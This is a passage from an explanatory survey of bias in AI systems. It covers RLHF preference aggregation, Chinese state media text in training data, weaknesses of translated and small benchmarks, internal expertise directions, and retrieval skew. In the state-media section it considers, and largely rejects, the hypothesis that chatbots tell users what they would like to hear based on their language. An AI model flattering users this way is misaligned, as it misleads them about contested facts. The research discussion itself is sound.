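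Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, one with strength β that keeps the model close to its starting point and one with strength α that rewards variety. If α is 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a 70% majority for answer A leads it to give A 70% of the time. In practice, they got the best results between this and the usual method, since quality fell as variety increased. One of their examples sets α at twice β. With a β of 0.1, the model would still give A 98.6% of the time, so a setting that makes stories more varied may do little for minority opinions.

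Even a model that matched the 70:30 split would show each user only one view. A single answer could present both, but ordinary comparisons may not reward that. Suppose 70% of judges prefer an answer giving only view A, then a balanced answer, then one giving only view B, and the other 30% have the reverse order. The first answer beats the balanced one by 70 to 30, so tuning favours it. Developers who want balanced answers would have to ask judges which answer treats the question fairly, instead of which one they like. The judges would still have to decide which views deserve space and how much.

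### Judgements that shouldn't follow opinion

All these repairs assume that a model should reflect what people prefer, but sometimes it shouldn't. If 30% of judges believe a false statement, a representative model would repeat it 30% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* therefore recommends matching people's preferences only where there is no single correct answer. Santurkar and colleagues add that matching some groups more closely could reproduce racist views, and that no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They offer their test as a way to find problems, and warn developers against treating a higher score as a goal.

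Averaging can also be the wrong way to combine judgements that all deserve respect. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mostly affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to judges from that group. With a small panel, as with a reweighted poll, this can leave a few people representing the whole group. If 2 of 40 judges belong to the group, each has to count 19 times for the group to have half the say.

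## State media in training data, 2023 to 2026

A government that controls newspapers can skew AI models by filling the web with its own account of politics, which developers then collect as training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced such text from Chinese newspapers to chatbots' answers in six studies. Only one study changed a model's training data, so the argument depends on how well the six sets of findings support each other.

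### From newspapers to training data

The researchers compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, with two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or selected. The first contained about 531,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and the second contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

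A document counted as a match if its overlap with a state article, measured in five-word sequences, reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two documents with 100 different sequences each, that means sharing 20. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The share was similar for documents mentioning football or the weather, but ranged from 3% to 24% for those naming political leaders or institutions.

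State media's share of the text on a topic matters more than its share of all training data, because a model learns about a leader mainly from text about that leader. If the state supplies 24 of every 100 documents on a leader, all favourable, and the other 76 are split evenly between favourable and critical, then 62 of the 100 are favourable. If censors also delete half of the 38 critical documents, 62 of the remaining 81 are favourable, or 77%. Adding state documents and deleting critical ones both raise the favourable share, and every remaining document could still be accurate.

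The matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own website by about 41 to 1. That comparison counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most of the matched documents share only some passages with state articles, and the researchers think the main cause is official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese web. A filter that blocked official sites would therefore miss most of the matched documents. Removing duplicates isn't enough either, because CulturaX's developers had already done so and the matches remained.

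Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorised. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially distinctive of state media and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so the models probably didn't complete them just because official language is easy to guess. In a sample of web text, 6% of the state phrases had only one continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary phrases. This is good evidence that the models had trained on the state phrases, though it can't show which sites the phrases came from.

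Governments may not have intended their control of the media to affect chatbots. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though they expect attempts in future.

### Adding state text to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model trained on very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with a different kind of Chinese text: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on similar topics, and ordinary web pages that didn't match state media. They then gave all three the same tuning in English.

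After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model's Chinese answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. No effect would give 50%. The figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. These are the researchers' examples of answers after 64,000 examples:

| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are its local elections fair and just? |
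|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the state punishes misconduct |
| Other state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but many rules are unfair |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads it | Yes, under a multi-party system |

Ordinary Chinese text also made answers more favourable, though less so than scripted news. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general. That text may reflect what people sincerely think or what they dare to publish, or it may contain official phrases too short to count as a match. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

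The result also held for a newer model, Llama 3.1, but it probably doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial models. The state text came last in pretraining, when new text tends to have the most influence, and Llama 2's training data contained little other Chinese text to offset it.

### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state media have influenced commercial models, the effect should be strongest when people ask questions in Chinese. In November 2023 the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions in Chinese and English about political leaders, institutions and systems. They translated the answers so that nine human raters could compare each pair without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. For questions about China, the raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close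 to chance.

The researchers then tested more systems, using language models as judges, and found that larger models were no less affected. The Chinese answer about China was more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus.

The next study used 952 questions from real people that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Most came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese conversations concern Chinese politics. In nearly half of the political conversations they examined, the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, so a slant can reach readers who never asked a chatbot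 for its opinion.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. When most speakers of a language live in one country, that country's media should supply much of the text in that language about its politics. The researchers asked about 134 questions per country in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable to the government as those in English, or less favourable.

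By the time the paper came out, the companies had replaced the models it tested, so the researchers repeated much of the work on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries (the original 37 plus China) between press freedom and how far answers in the national language favour the government. Answers tend to favour the government more where the press is less free, and a straight line based on press freedom accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries. The correlation doesn't measure how strongly any single answer leans.

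Every newer model also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Messing reports that the newer models completed far more of the memorised phrases than the older ones did. But according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models were allowed longer completions and got different instructions, which may explain some of the increase.

The researchers also changed how they handled refusals. The original study counted a refusal as an answer, but the rerun dropped any question that a model refused in either language. In the country comparison, *Cross-National Audit* gives refusal rates of 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. When a third of the questions are missing, the rest may not be typical of the full set.

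### What else could explain the pattern

Only the experiment with added text shows that state media cause more favourable answers, and it shows this only for small open models. The Chinese and English comparisons are also experiments, but they vary the language of the question, so they show that language changes the answer without showing why. The comparison of countries is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The search of CulturaX and the memory test show only that state media text was in the training data.

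Tuning might explain some of the gap. If developers teach a model in English to mention criticism of governments, that behavior may carry over poorly to other languages. In the Llama experiment, tuning the model in Chinese instead of English made the effect of state text smaller. But weak tuning would not lead a model to praise governments unless its training text already leaned that way. A shortage of text also seems insufficient to explain the country pattern, since Estonia, whose language has few speakers, is among the countries with the freest press, and India is among those with the least free.

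A developer's choices can also matter more than the language. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared 7,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and found differences between both models and languages. Waight and colleagues judged DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts. That gap doesn't show whether DeepSeek's training text or its tuning is responsible.

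Models may instead be adapting to their users. A chatbot might infer that someone writing in Chinese is Chinese, and give the answer that person would like. Simple flattery should also make answers in Swedish more favourable to Sweden, but the countries with the freest press showed no such boost. In the Llama experiment, scripted Chinese news also made answers in Japanese more favourable to China's government. Japanese readers are unlikely to want that, so a better explanation is that Japanese shares many characters with Chinese. A model might still adapt in a subtler way, by imitating how people in a country usually talk about their government. It would presumably have learned this from the same text, so the two explanations overlap.

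The choice of English as the baseline is a more serious difficulty, because English text has slants of its own. The comparison measures only a difference:

measured gap = (lean in the national language) − (lean in English)

The gap between Chinese and English answers could come from hostile English answers instead of favourable Chinese ones. If English text is harsher about less free countries, that could also produce the correlation with press freedom. Waight and colleagues tested this by repeating the original country comparison on 30% of the questions, with Spanish and Chinese as baselines instead of English. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese as the baseline. Chinese is a demanding test because Chinese state media often defend other authoritarian governments. English alone is therefore unlikely to create the pattern, but no baseline is neutral and the true size of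 each lean remains unknown.

Comparing a model's answers across languages also misses a bias that appears in both. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English one only 59% of the time, a smaller gap than many other models had, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. When compared with the other models, it was the most favourable in both languages. If a company translated every question into English before answering, the gap between languages would disappear, but any slant in the English answers would remain.

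### Favourable answers and false ones

The judges decided which answer reflected more positively on a leader, institution or country, without checking whether the answers were true. One of the questions was how people should evaluate Deng Xiaoping, China's leader in the 1980s. One answer could describe the market reforms and the growth that followed, while another could add that the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. The first answer is more favourable, but neither contains a factual error.

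Some of the answers in the Llama experiment contained errors. The model trained on ordinary web pages, not the one trained on scripted news, produced the statement that China has a multi-party electoral system. That is false in the ordinary sense, because the other legal parties accept the Communist Party's leadership and can't compete with it for power. The scripted-news model's answer that China is a democracy is harder to classify, because China fails the usual test of competitive national elections but meets its government's own definition of democracy.

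NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, though ten claims are too few to give a general error rate. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the sources available in each language. Some of these chatbots search the web before answering, so training data may be only part of the cause.

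Abundant text can also produce wrong answers when nobody is using it to promote a government. Waight and colleagues asked three models at what age children should receive various vaccines, using the main languages of 59 countries but not naming a country. Where a country's official advice differed from that of the United States, the models gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time. That age is wrong for a parent in most of the places where people speak the language. The models were more likely to give a country's own schedule when more of the language's speakers lived there.

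## Benchmarks since 2021: how tests hide gaps

A model that gives American vaccination ages to parents everywhere would do well on a test translated from American medical questions, because the test has the same skew as the model. A benchmark can also hide a gap if it includes too few questions about a small group or averages that group's results with everyone else's.

### Too few questions

A test score is an estimate from a sample of questions, so it has a margin of error like a poll's. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% margin is roughly:

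margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When a model answers 70% of questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 questions, 9 points for 100 and 13 points for 50. Suppose 50 questions in a 1,000-question test concern a small group, and the model's true accuracy is 60% on those questions and 70% on the rest. Its expected overall score is 69.5%, too close to 70% to reveal the gap. Even if the score is split by group, a standard significance test would detect the gap only about three times in ten.

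Reducing the group's margin of error to 3 points takes roughly 900 questions about that group. If the group kept its 5% share, the whole test would need 18,000 questions. The test can be smaller if it over-represents the group on purpose, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with dark-skinned women in their face test.

Small samples can also create gaps that aren't real. If a model is right 70% of the time in each of 60 languages, and a benchmark has 100 questions per language, the lowest of the 60 scores will typically be about 59%. Running the same test five times doesn't solve this, because it averages out variation in the model's answers but not the effect of which questions were chosen. Several recent multilingual tests have about 100 questions per language, so they can show large gaps but can't reliably rank languages with similar scores.

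### English questions in other languages

The easiest way to test many languages is to translate an English test. For *MKQA*, Longpre, Lu and Daiber (2020) took 10,000 questions that real users had asked in English and had bilingual translators put them into 25 other languages and dialects. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025) still used the Korean, Finnish and Chinese versions to test systems that answer from fetched documents.

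The questions in Longpre and colleagues' test came from English-speaking users and were translated into 25 other languages. One asks who wrote *Clear and Present Danger*, an American thriller. Another concerns *Man v. Food*, an American television show with eight seasons in English but only five in German. Longpre and colleagues had people check about 1% of the data and found that local differences like this made fewer than 4% of the answers wrong. The thriller has the same author in every country, but this check for factual error can't show whether people in Thailand would ask about it. A model could therefore do well on the test in Thai while knowing little of what Thai speakers want to know.

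The most widely translated test is MMLU, a 2021 collection of English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked people to examine 50 questions from each subject, with at least three judging each question. By majority vote, 28% of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of those that required regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Knowledge of the United States was necessary for 73.9% of the questions about Western culture. In the subject on moral scenarios, test-takers are told to apply American moral standards.

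Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each of 42 languages. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank when they removed the culture-specific questions, and 5.7 did when they used only those questions. The first change is small partly because the remaining questions make up 72% of the original sample. The second may not be due to culture alone. There were only 792 culture-specific questions, compared with 2,058 others, so chance affects those rankings more. More than half of the culture-specific questions also came from the humanities, compared with a tenth of the others, so the change may partly reflect how models perform in different subjects. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, rankings were still less stable on the culture-specific ones, so the number of questions can't be the whole explanation.

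Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, made a more direct comparison. They gave 29 models a translated MMLU and tests written locally in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

The 29 models make 406 pairs. For Swedish university entrance and professional exams, τ was 0.89, so if we ignore ties, the two tests ranked roughly 22 pairs in opposite orders. For questions about Swedish people and events, τ was 0.51, and the number rose to roughly 100.

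Local content didn't always lower the agreement. On the Danish citizenship test, where about 95% of the questions are culture-specific, τ was 0.82. The agreement may be high because strong models tend to do well on every test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score helped to predict the local score after accounting for a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It clearly did in four of seven comparisons and may have in two others, but it didn't for the questions about Swedish people and events. Those questions were the only ones without multiple-choice options, which could explain some of the difference.

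Even perfect agreement on rankings wouldn't show that the scores are right. If every model scored 30 points lower on local questions than on translated ones, the rankings would match, but the translated test would greatly overstate how well the models serve local users.

### The case for translated tests

The main argument for translating a test is that its scores can then be compared across languages. Longpre and colleagues point to TyDi, an earlier test with questions from native speakers. The share of its questions that had an answer in the supplied text ranged from 22% in Korean to 69% in Arabic, which makes it hard to tell why a system scores differently in the two languages.

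Using the same questions in every language also makes a real gap easier to detect. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in Swedish and 60 of 100 in Yoruba. If the questions are different, the margin of error on that 10-point gap is about 13 points, so the gap could be due to chance. If the questions are the same, most of the results will match. Suppose the model gets 12 questions right only in Swedish and 2 right only in Yoruba. The margin of error then falls to about 7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

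Translating an existing test also takes less work than writing local questions. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote and checked the local questions for *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge, and its official version has only 100 questions per language.

A translated test compares languages only on the subjects it covers. Equal scores in English and Thai on questions about American television show that a model can handle Thai, but not that it knows much about Thailand. Thellmann and colleagues conclude that translated tests are most defensible when their content overlaps with what the developer wants to measure. By that standard, a translated science exam is a reasonable test of a model for use in Swedish schools, but a poor test of whether it can help someone deal with a Swedish tax office.

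Translation doesn't always keep questions equally hard, either. *Global PIQA* also has a translated half, and its developers had to drop a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no words for north, south, east and west. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on machine-translated Yoruba questions than on human-translated ones. The researchers suspect that the models learned their Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test would overstate how well these models understand the Yoruba that people write.

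*Global PIQA* shows what each kind of question can miss. In Lingala, spoken in Central Africa, the best score by any model was 92% on translated questions and 72% on local ones. The real difference is probably larger, because the translated questions have four options and the local ones have two. A simple correction removes the expected lucky guesses:

share known = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

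In Lingala, the scores were 89% on the translated questions and 44% on the local ones. But in Isoko, a Nigerian language, the best scores were 60% on translated questions and 96% on local ones. Local questions aren't always harder, and their difficulty varies a lot between languages.

### What an average leaves out

Some systems average over 90% on both halves of *Global PIQA*. But on the translated half, even the best system scores 68 points lower in its weakest language than in its strongest. The overall score doesn't show which users get the wrong answers.

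Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, built a test of 1,064 factual questions from local sources in 11 languages. For only 43 of the 913 non-English questions could they find direct evidence in English, so a model can't do well just by translating what it knows from English pages. Their main score combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right when it attempts an answer. These are the results for four of the 21 models:

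| Model | All languages | French | Korean | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 79.7 | 73.9 | 56.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 62.4 | 44.5 | 58.5 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 50.4 | 57.0 | 45.2 | 50.7 | 45.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 68.9 | 62.8 | 11.3 | 16.9 |

The last two models have almost the same average, but a Chinese speaker would find them very different. Claude's low scores may come partly from declining to answer. It declined 38.8% of questions across all languages, compared with 2.8% for Seed, and gave fewer wrong answers than any other model. A refusal is less harmful than a confident error for many users, but the combined score doesn't separate the two.

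*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows an even wider gap. In this test, 167 native speakers wrote about 100 riddles for each of 62 communities, defined by language and country. One riddle is to name "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so the date is 9 November, which they call *Schicksalstag*, the day of fate. A model that can give the name for 9 November could still fail, because it first has to work out which date the riddle refers to.

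Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 79.4%, but averaged only 43% in the eight hardest communities. No model got above 22% in Lumasaba, a Ugandan language, or Mongondow, an Indonesian one. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. If all 57 communities in the main results count equally, Gemini averaged about 85% in the other 49. Bringing the eight hardest up to that level would raise its overall score by only six points, so a developer who looks only at the average has little reason to work on them.

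Language is only one of the obstacles. Nguyen and colleagues translated riddles from five of the hardest communities into English, but this closed only about a fifth of the gap with communities whose languages have plenty of web text. Sudanese Arabic is among the eight hardest, even though the web has plenty of Arabic.

The marking method can also distort the comparison. Software that accepted only exact matches with the expected answer rejected about 47% of correct answers, and it lowered weaker models' scores the most. Native speakers therefore had to mark many of the answers as well as write the riddles.

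Local tests have biases of their own. Most communities in *CulturalRiddles* had only one or two writers, so 100 riddles may reflect one person's interests. In a survey of the writers, 46% said they had tried their riddles on AI tools to judge the difficulty. Chen and colleagues' question writers did much the same, and reviewers could replace questions that models answered easily. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. They also date from the first half of 2026 or shortly after, and newer models may do better.

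### Tests of bias itself

Some benchmarks try to measure bias directly, but their results can depend on how they let a model answer. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three small open models the same 360 questions in several formats. Depending on the format, the models picked from a list, rated how far they agreed with a statement, or answered in their own words. In one scenario, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing it, and the question is who is bad at maths.

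Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models when it picked from a list and the least biased when it answered freely. A free answer lets a model avoid choosing anyone, which lowers its bias score. Not choosing can be the right response, since half the scenarios don't contain enough information to answer the question. But the software that sorted the free answers may have missed subtler bias.

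Averaging the ratings also hid bias. A model that strongly agrees with a stereotype half the time and strongly disagrees the other half averages zero, the same as a model that is always neutral. Merzlyakova and colleagues found averages near zero alongside many extreme answers.

They found a similar reversal using questions from Santurkar and colleagues' test of whose opinions models express. Of the three models, Mistral matched American opinion best when picking from a list but worst when giving ratings. A claim that one model is closer to public opinion than another may therefore hold for only one answer format.

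Merzlyakova and colleagues also cite earlier work in which multiple-choice and free-text measures of bias correlated only weakly. Their own experiment used answers to set questions, not longer writing such as stories or job references. Longer writing can also be biased in what it mentions or leaves out, and finding omissions takes a different kind of test. A low bias score on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model's job references will be fair.

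### Differences inside the model

A model can also process information about people differently without showing it in the answers that a test measures. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in three small open models. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it read statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and by beginners. Subtracting the beginners' average from the experts' average gave a direction in the model's internal activity, which they call e. The model's estimate of a user's expertise is how far its activity h lies along that direction:

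expertise score = (h · e) / |e|

Fuentes and Mueller checked that this direction affects behaviour by pushing the models' activity along it while they were running. Pushing towards "expert" made the answers harder to read, and pushing towards "beginner" made them easier. In a separate hiring task, the smallest model recommended 49.6% of candidates without a push, 74.6% with a push towards "expert" and 24.8% with a push the other way.

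The models then answered 2,000 questions about work in 20 occupations, with a sentence added about the user's gender, race, income, age or education. Race and gender changed the internal score but had little effect on the reading level of the answers. The direction of the change varied between models. One gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while another gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Income affected both the score and the reading level, so users received different answers depending on their income.

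The evidence on race and gender is uncertain. The paper's text reports differences in the internal scores, but the caption to its main chart says differences by race and gender weren't significant. Reading level is also a narrow measure. Two answers can be equally hard to read even if one gives worse advice, so this test could miss a gap in the answers too.

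## Retrieval since 2024: what search leaves out

A model that never learned a local fact can look it up. Google began putting AI-written summaries above its search results in May 2024, and many chatbots now search the web before they answer. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) gives the usual reason for expecting search to fill gaps in training data, which is that facts about regions such as Latin America appear too rarely in pretraining text for models to memorise them reliably. A model that answers from documents can use a fact that appears on only one page, provided the search finds that page.

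### Five steps from question to answer

Suppose someone in Lima asks a chatbot, in Spanish, why the city's bus drivers are on strike. A typical RAG system answers in five steps, and a skew can enter at any of them.

The system can only find pages in its index, a collection of pages copied and prepared in advance. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 78% of the world's web domains are registered in the United States or Europe, so some places have far more pages to find.

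Next, a model rewrites the question as one or more short search queries. If it writes them in English, the search will mostly find English pages about Lima.

A retriever then turns the query into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with embeddings of the passages in the index:

score = (embedding of the query) · (embedding of the passage)

The retriever keeps the passages with the highest scores, often 50 of them. An embedding reflects language, dialect and style as well as meaning, so all of these can affect the score. Many chatbots instead use an ordinary search engine for this step and inherit its ranking.

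A reranker compares the question with each of those passages more closely and keeps about five. If the best explanation of the strike ranks sixth, the model never receives it.

Finally, the model writes an answer from the passages it received. It may leave some out, or merge the drivers' account with the city government's.

Small skews at several steps add up. Suppose half the relevant pages in the index are Peruvian, and the retriever, the reranker and the model writing the answer each keep Peruvian pages 80% as often as other pages. The odds that a page is Peruvian start at 1 to 1 and become

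odds = 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

which is a share of 0.512/1.512, or 34%. Peruvian pages fall from half of the material to a third, although none of the steps looks badly skewed.

### News about Latin America

About 10% of people across 48 countries now use chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier, according to a survey that Kerche and colleagues cite. Their own study, from November 2026, compared the news sources that chatbots and search engines return for the same questions. It used 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in nine Latin American countries, drawn from GDELT, a database that groups worldwide news coverage by event.

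A language model wrote a question about each event. The researchers put the questions to three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and to four language models with web search, making 49,207 requests in all. They varied the user's location and language. A "local" asked from the country in its own language, and a "tourist" asked from the country in English. A "diaspora" user asked from the United States in the country's language, and a "foreigner" asked from the United States in English.

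On average, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned to local users were domestic. All four models returned a smaller share. Perplexity's was about 30%, more than a quarter below the search engine average. The table shows differences from that average in percentage points, with brackets around those that could be due to chance.

| User | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Grok 3 | Perplexity Sonar |
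|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | −3.6 | −9.2 | −9.5 | −11.6 |
| Diaspora | (+1.5) | −4.1 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Tourist | +5.9 | (+1.0) | −7.6 | −3.7 |
| Foreigner | +3.4 | (−0.4) | −2.3 | +1.8 |

Only local users got less domestic news from every model than from the search engines. GPT-4o mini gave tourists and foreigners more domestic news than the search engines did. The size of the gap also depends on the search engine, because Google returned the smallest share of domestic news of the three engines. Compared with Google alone, GPT-4o mini's shortfall for local users was not statistically significant.

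Kerche and colleagues also measured how often different answers rely on the same outlets. Let C be the chance that an outlet picked at random from one answer matches one picked at random from another:

effective number of outlets = 1 / C

If every answer cited one outlet, drawn evenly from 20, C would be 1/20 and the effective number 20. For foreigners' questions about a single country, the search engines had effective numbers of 80 to 87 and the models 12 to 45. For local users, GPT-4o mini (16) and Perplexity (18) were below all three search engines, but Claude (29) and Grok (42) were above Google (24). The evidence that language models use less diverse news is therefore much stronger for English questions than for local ones.

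The choice of events limits what can be concluded from these figures. GDELT has gaps, and the study dropped events with fewer than five mentions, so it leaves out stories that only one local paper covered. Domestic sources may matter most for those stories. Some questions also had little to do with the country they were filed under. One "Mexican" example is about a weekend festival in the Quad Cities, on the border of Iowa and Illinois, and a "Brazilian" one is about when Hamas will release a hostage. Such questions probably lower the domestic share for every system, so 41.3% is a poor estimate of how much domestic news Latin Americans usually see. They affect the comparison between models and search engines less, because both got the same questions.

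The comparison has weaknesses too. The researchers counted every source the other models retrieved, but for GPT-4o mini they could count only the sources it cited. They used French for the Haiti queries, although most Haitians speak Haitian Creole. All four models are now old, and newer ones may search differently.

Domestic share also doesn't measure accuracy, and the study didn't check whether the answers were right. When asked who had campaigned for the release of an American veteran held in Venezuela, Grok first cited five American news organisations and an Indian newspaper. They may well have reported the release correctly, and a Venezuelan outlet might have repeated its government's account. There is no agreed figure for how much of the news should be domestic. Kerche and colleagues want a mixture of local and international sources, and use the search engines only for comparison.

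### Health sources in Google and Baidu summaries

For health questions, the language of the query can matter more than where the user is. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, ran 120 popular health queries on Google in 11 countries and on Baidu, China's largest search engine. Counting translations, that made 1,920 searches. They then examined which websites the AI-written summaries cited. In four Asian countries they ran the same queries in English and in another language spoken there:

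| Country | Local sources, English query | Local sources, other language |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |

The study translated its queries only into Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the Malaysian queries seem to have been in Chinese. Queries in Malay, the national language, might give a different figure.

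English queries from Australia got 48.2% local sources, but those from India got 2.3% and those from Nigeria 0.2%. English is an official language in India and Nigeria, and many people there use it to look things up. The Indian and Nigerian figures are probably too low, because Zha and Chang counted a source as local only if its address ended in .in or .ng, so a Lagos hospital with a .com address would count as foreign. The comparison between languages is more reliable, because the same rule applies to both.

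Both companies' summaries often cited the companies' own platforms. YouTube, which belongs to Google's parent company, was the most cited site in the United States, ahead of the Mayo Clinic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On Baidu, an independent medical site came first, followed by Baidu's encyclopedia and other Baidu services. The reason may be the large amount of health material on YouTube and Baidu rather than favouritism. But readers can learn little from a YouTube address about who made the video. The most cited channels included those of several hospitals and The Infographics Show, which has no medical institution behind it.

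Zha and Chang didn't check the medical accuracy of the summaries. A good American page is enough to answer some questions, such as how to treat a mild burn. But the correct answer to others, such as whether abortion is legal, depends on the country, so a summary that relied on American pages could mislead someone in Lagos.

### Useful passages in other languages

The news and health studies measured only the final sources. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, examined the reranker separately. They used about 2,700 questions in 13 languages from MKQA, a test that Longpre and colleagues made by translating questions users had asked in English. For each question, a retriever fetched 50 passages from Wikipedia in all 13 languages, and a reranker chose five of them.

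Most of the chosen passages were in English or the language of the question. For one widely used reranker, the paper gives their combined share as "more than 70%" in its introduction but "around 60%" in its results, so the size of the preference is uncertain.

To estimate how much this hurt the answers, the researchers sorted the 50 passages by language and kept up to five in each. A model wrote a separate answer from each language's passages, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. The score is the share of three-character sequences in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. In one setting, where a small Llama model wrote the answers, the average rose from 48.9 with the ordinary reranker to 63.6 with the best language for each question. The best answers came from passages in many different languages, not mainly English or the language of the question.

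No real reranker could reach that ceiling, because the researchers chose the language after seeing the scores. Suppose two sets of passages each lead to a right answer half the time, independently. At least one of them will then be right 75% of the time, even though neither is better. The finding that useful evidence is widely spread also depends partly on how the researchers counted ties. When several languages tied for the best score, they split the credit equally, so a question that a model could answer from any language counted as evidence spread over all of them.

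The paper's main example is the question "Who plays the blue lady in The Fifth Element?" The answer is the French actress Maïwenn, whose name was in a German passage that the reranker put tenth. The reranker gave the model five other passages about the film, none of which contained the answer, and the model named Milla Jovovich, the film's star. Those passages were in Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese, so a preference for English can't explain the mistake. It fits the paper's finding that the correlation between the reranker's scores and answer quality was below 0.2.

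Wang and colleagues propose a repair called LAURA, which trains the reranker on passages that have proved useful. For each training question, they fetch 100 passages, keep up to five per language, and find which languages' passages lead four language models to the best answers. They then test those passages one at a time and keep the ones that lead to an average score above 0.8. The reranker learns to give a useful passage a higher score than the rest by minimising

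loss = −(score of the useful passage) + log(sum of e^score over all passages in the list)

LAURA brought the mixture of languages much closer to the mixture in the best answers, but in the same Llama setting the average score rose only from 48.9 to 49.9, about 7% of the distance to the ceiling. Averaged over all settings, Portuguese gained 2.8 points, while Japanese, Chinese and Korean, which are among the lowest-scoring languages, did not change significantly. The small gain suggests that the preference for certain languages is only part of the reranker's problem, although the ceiling was too high.

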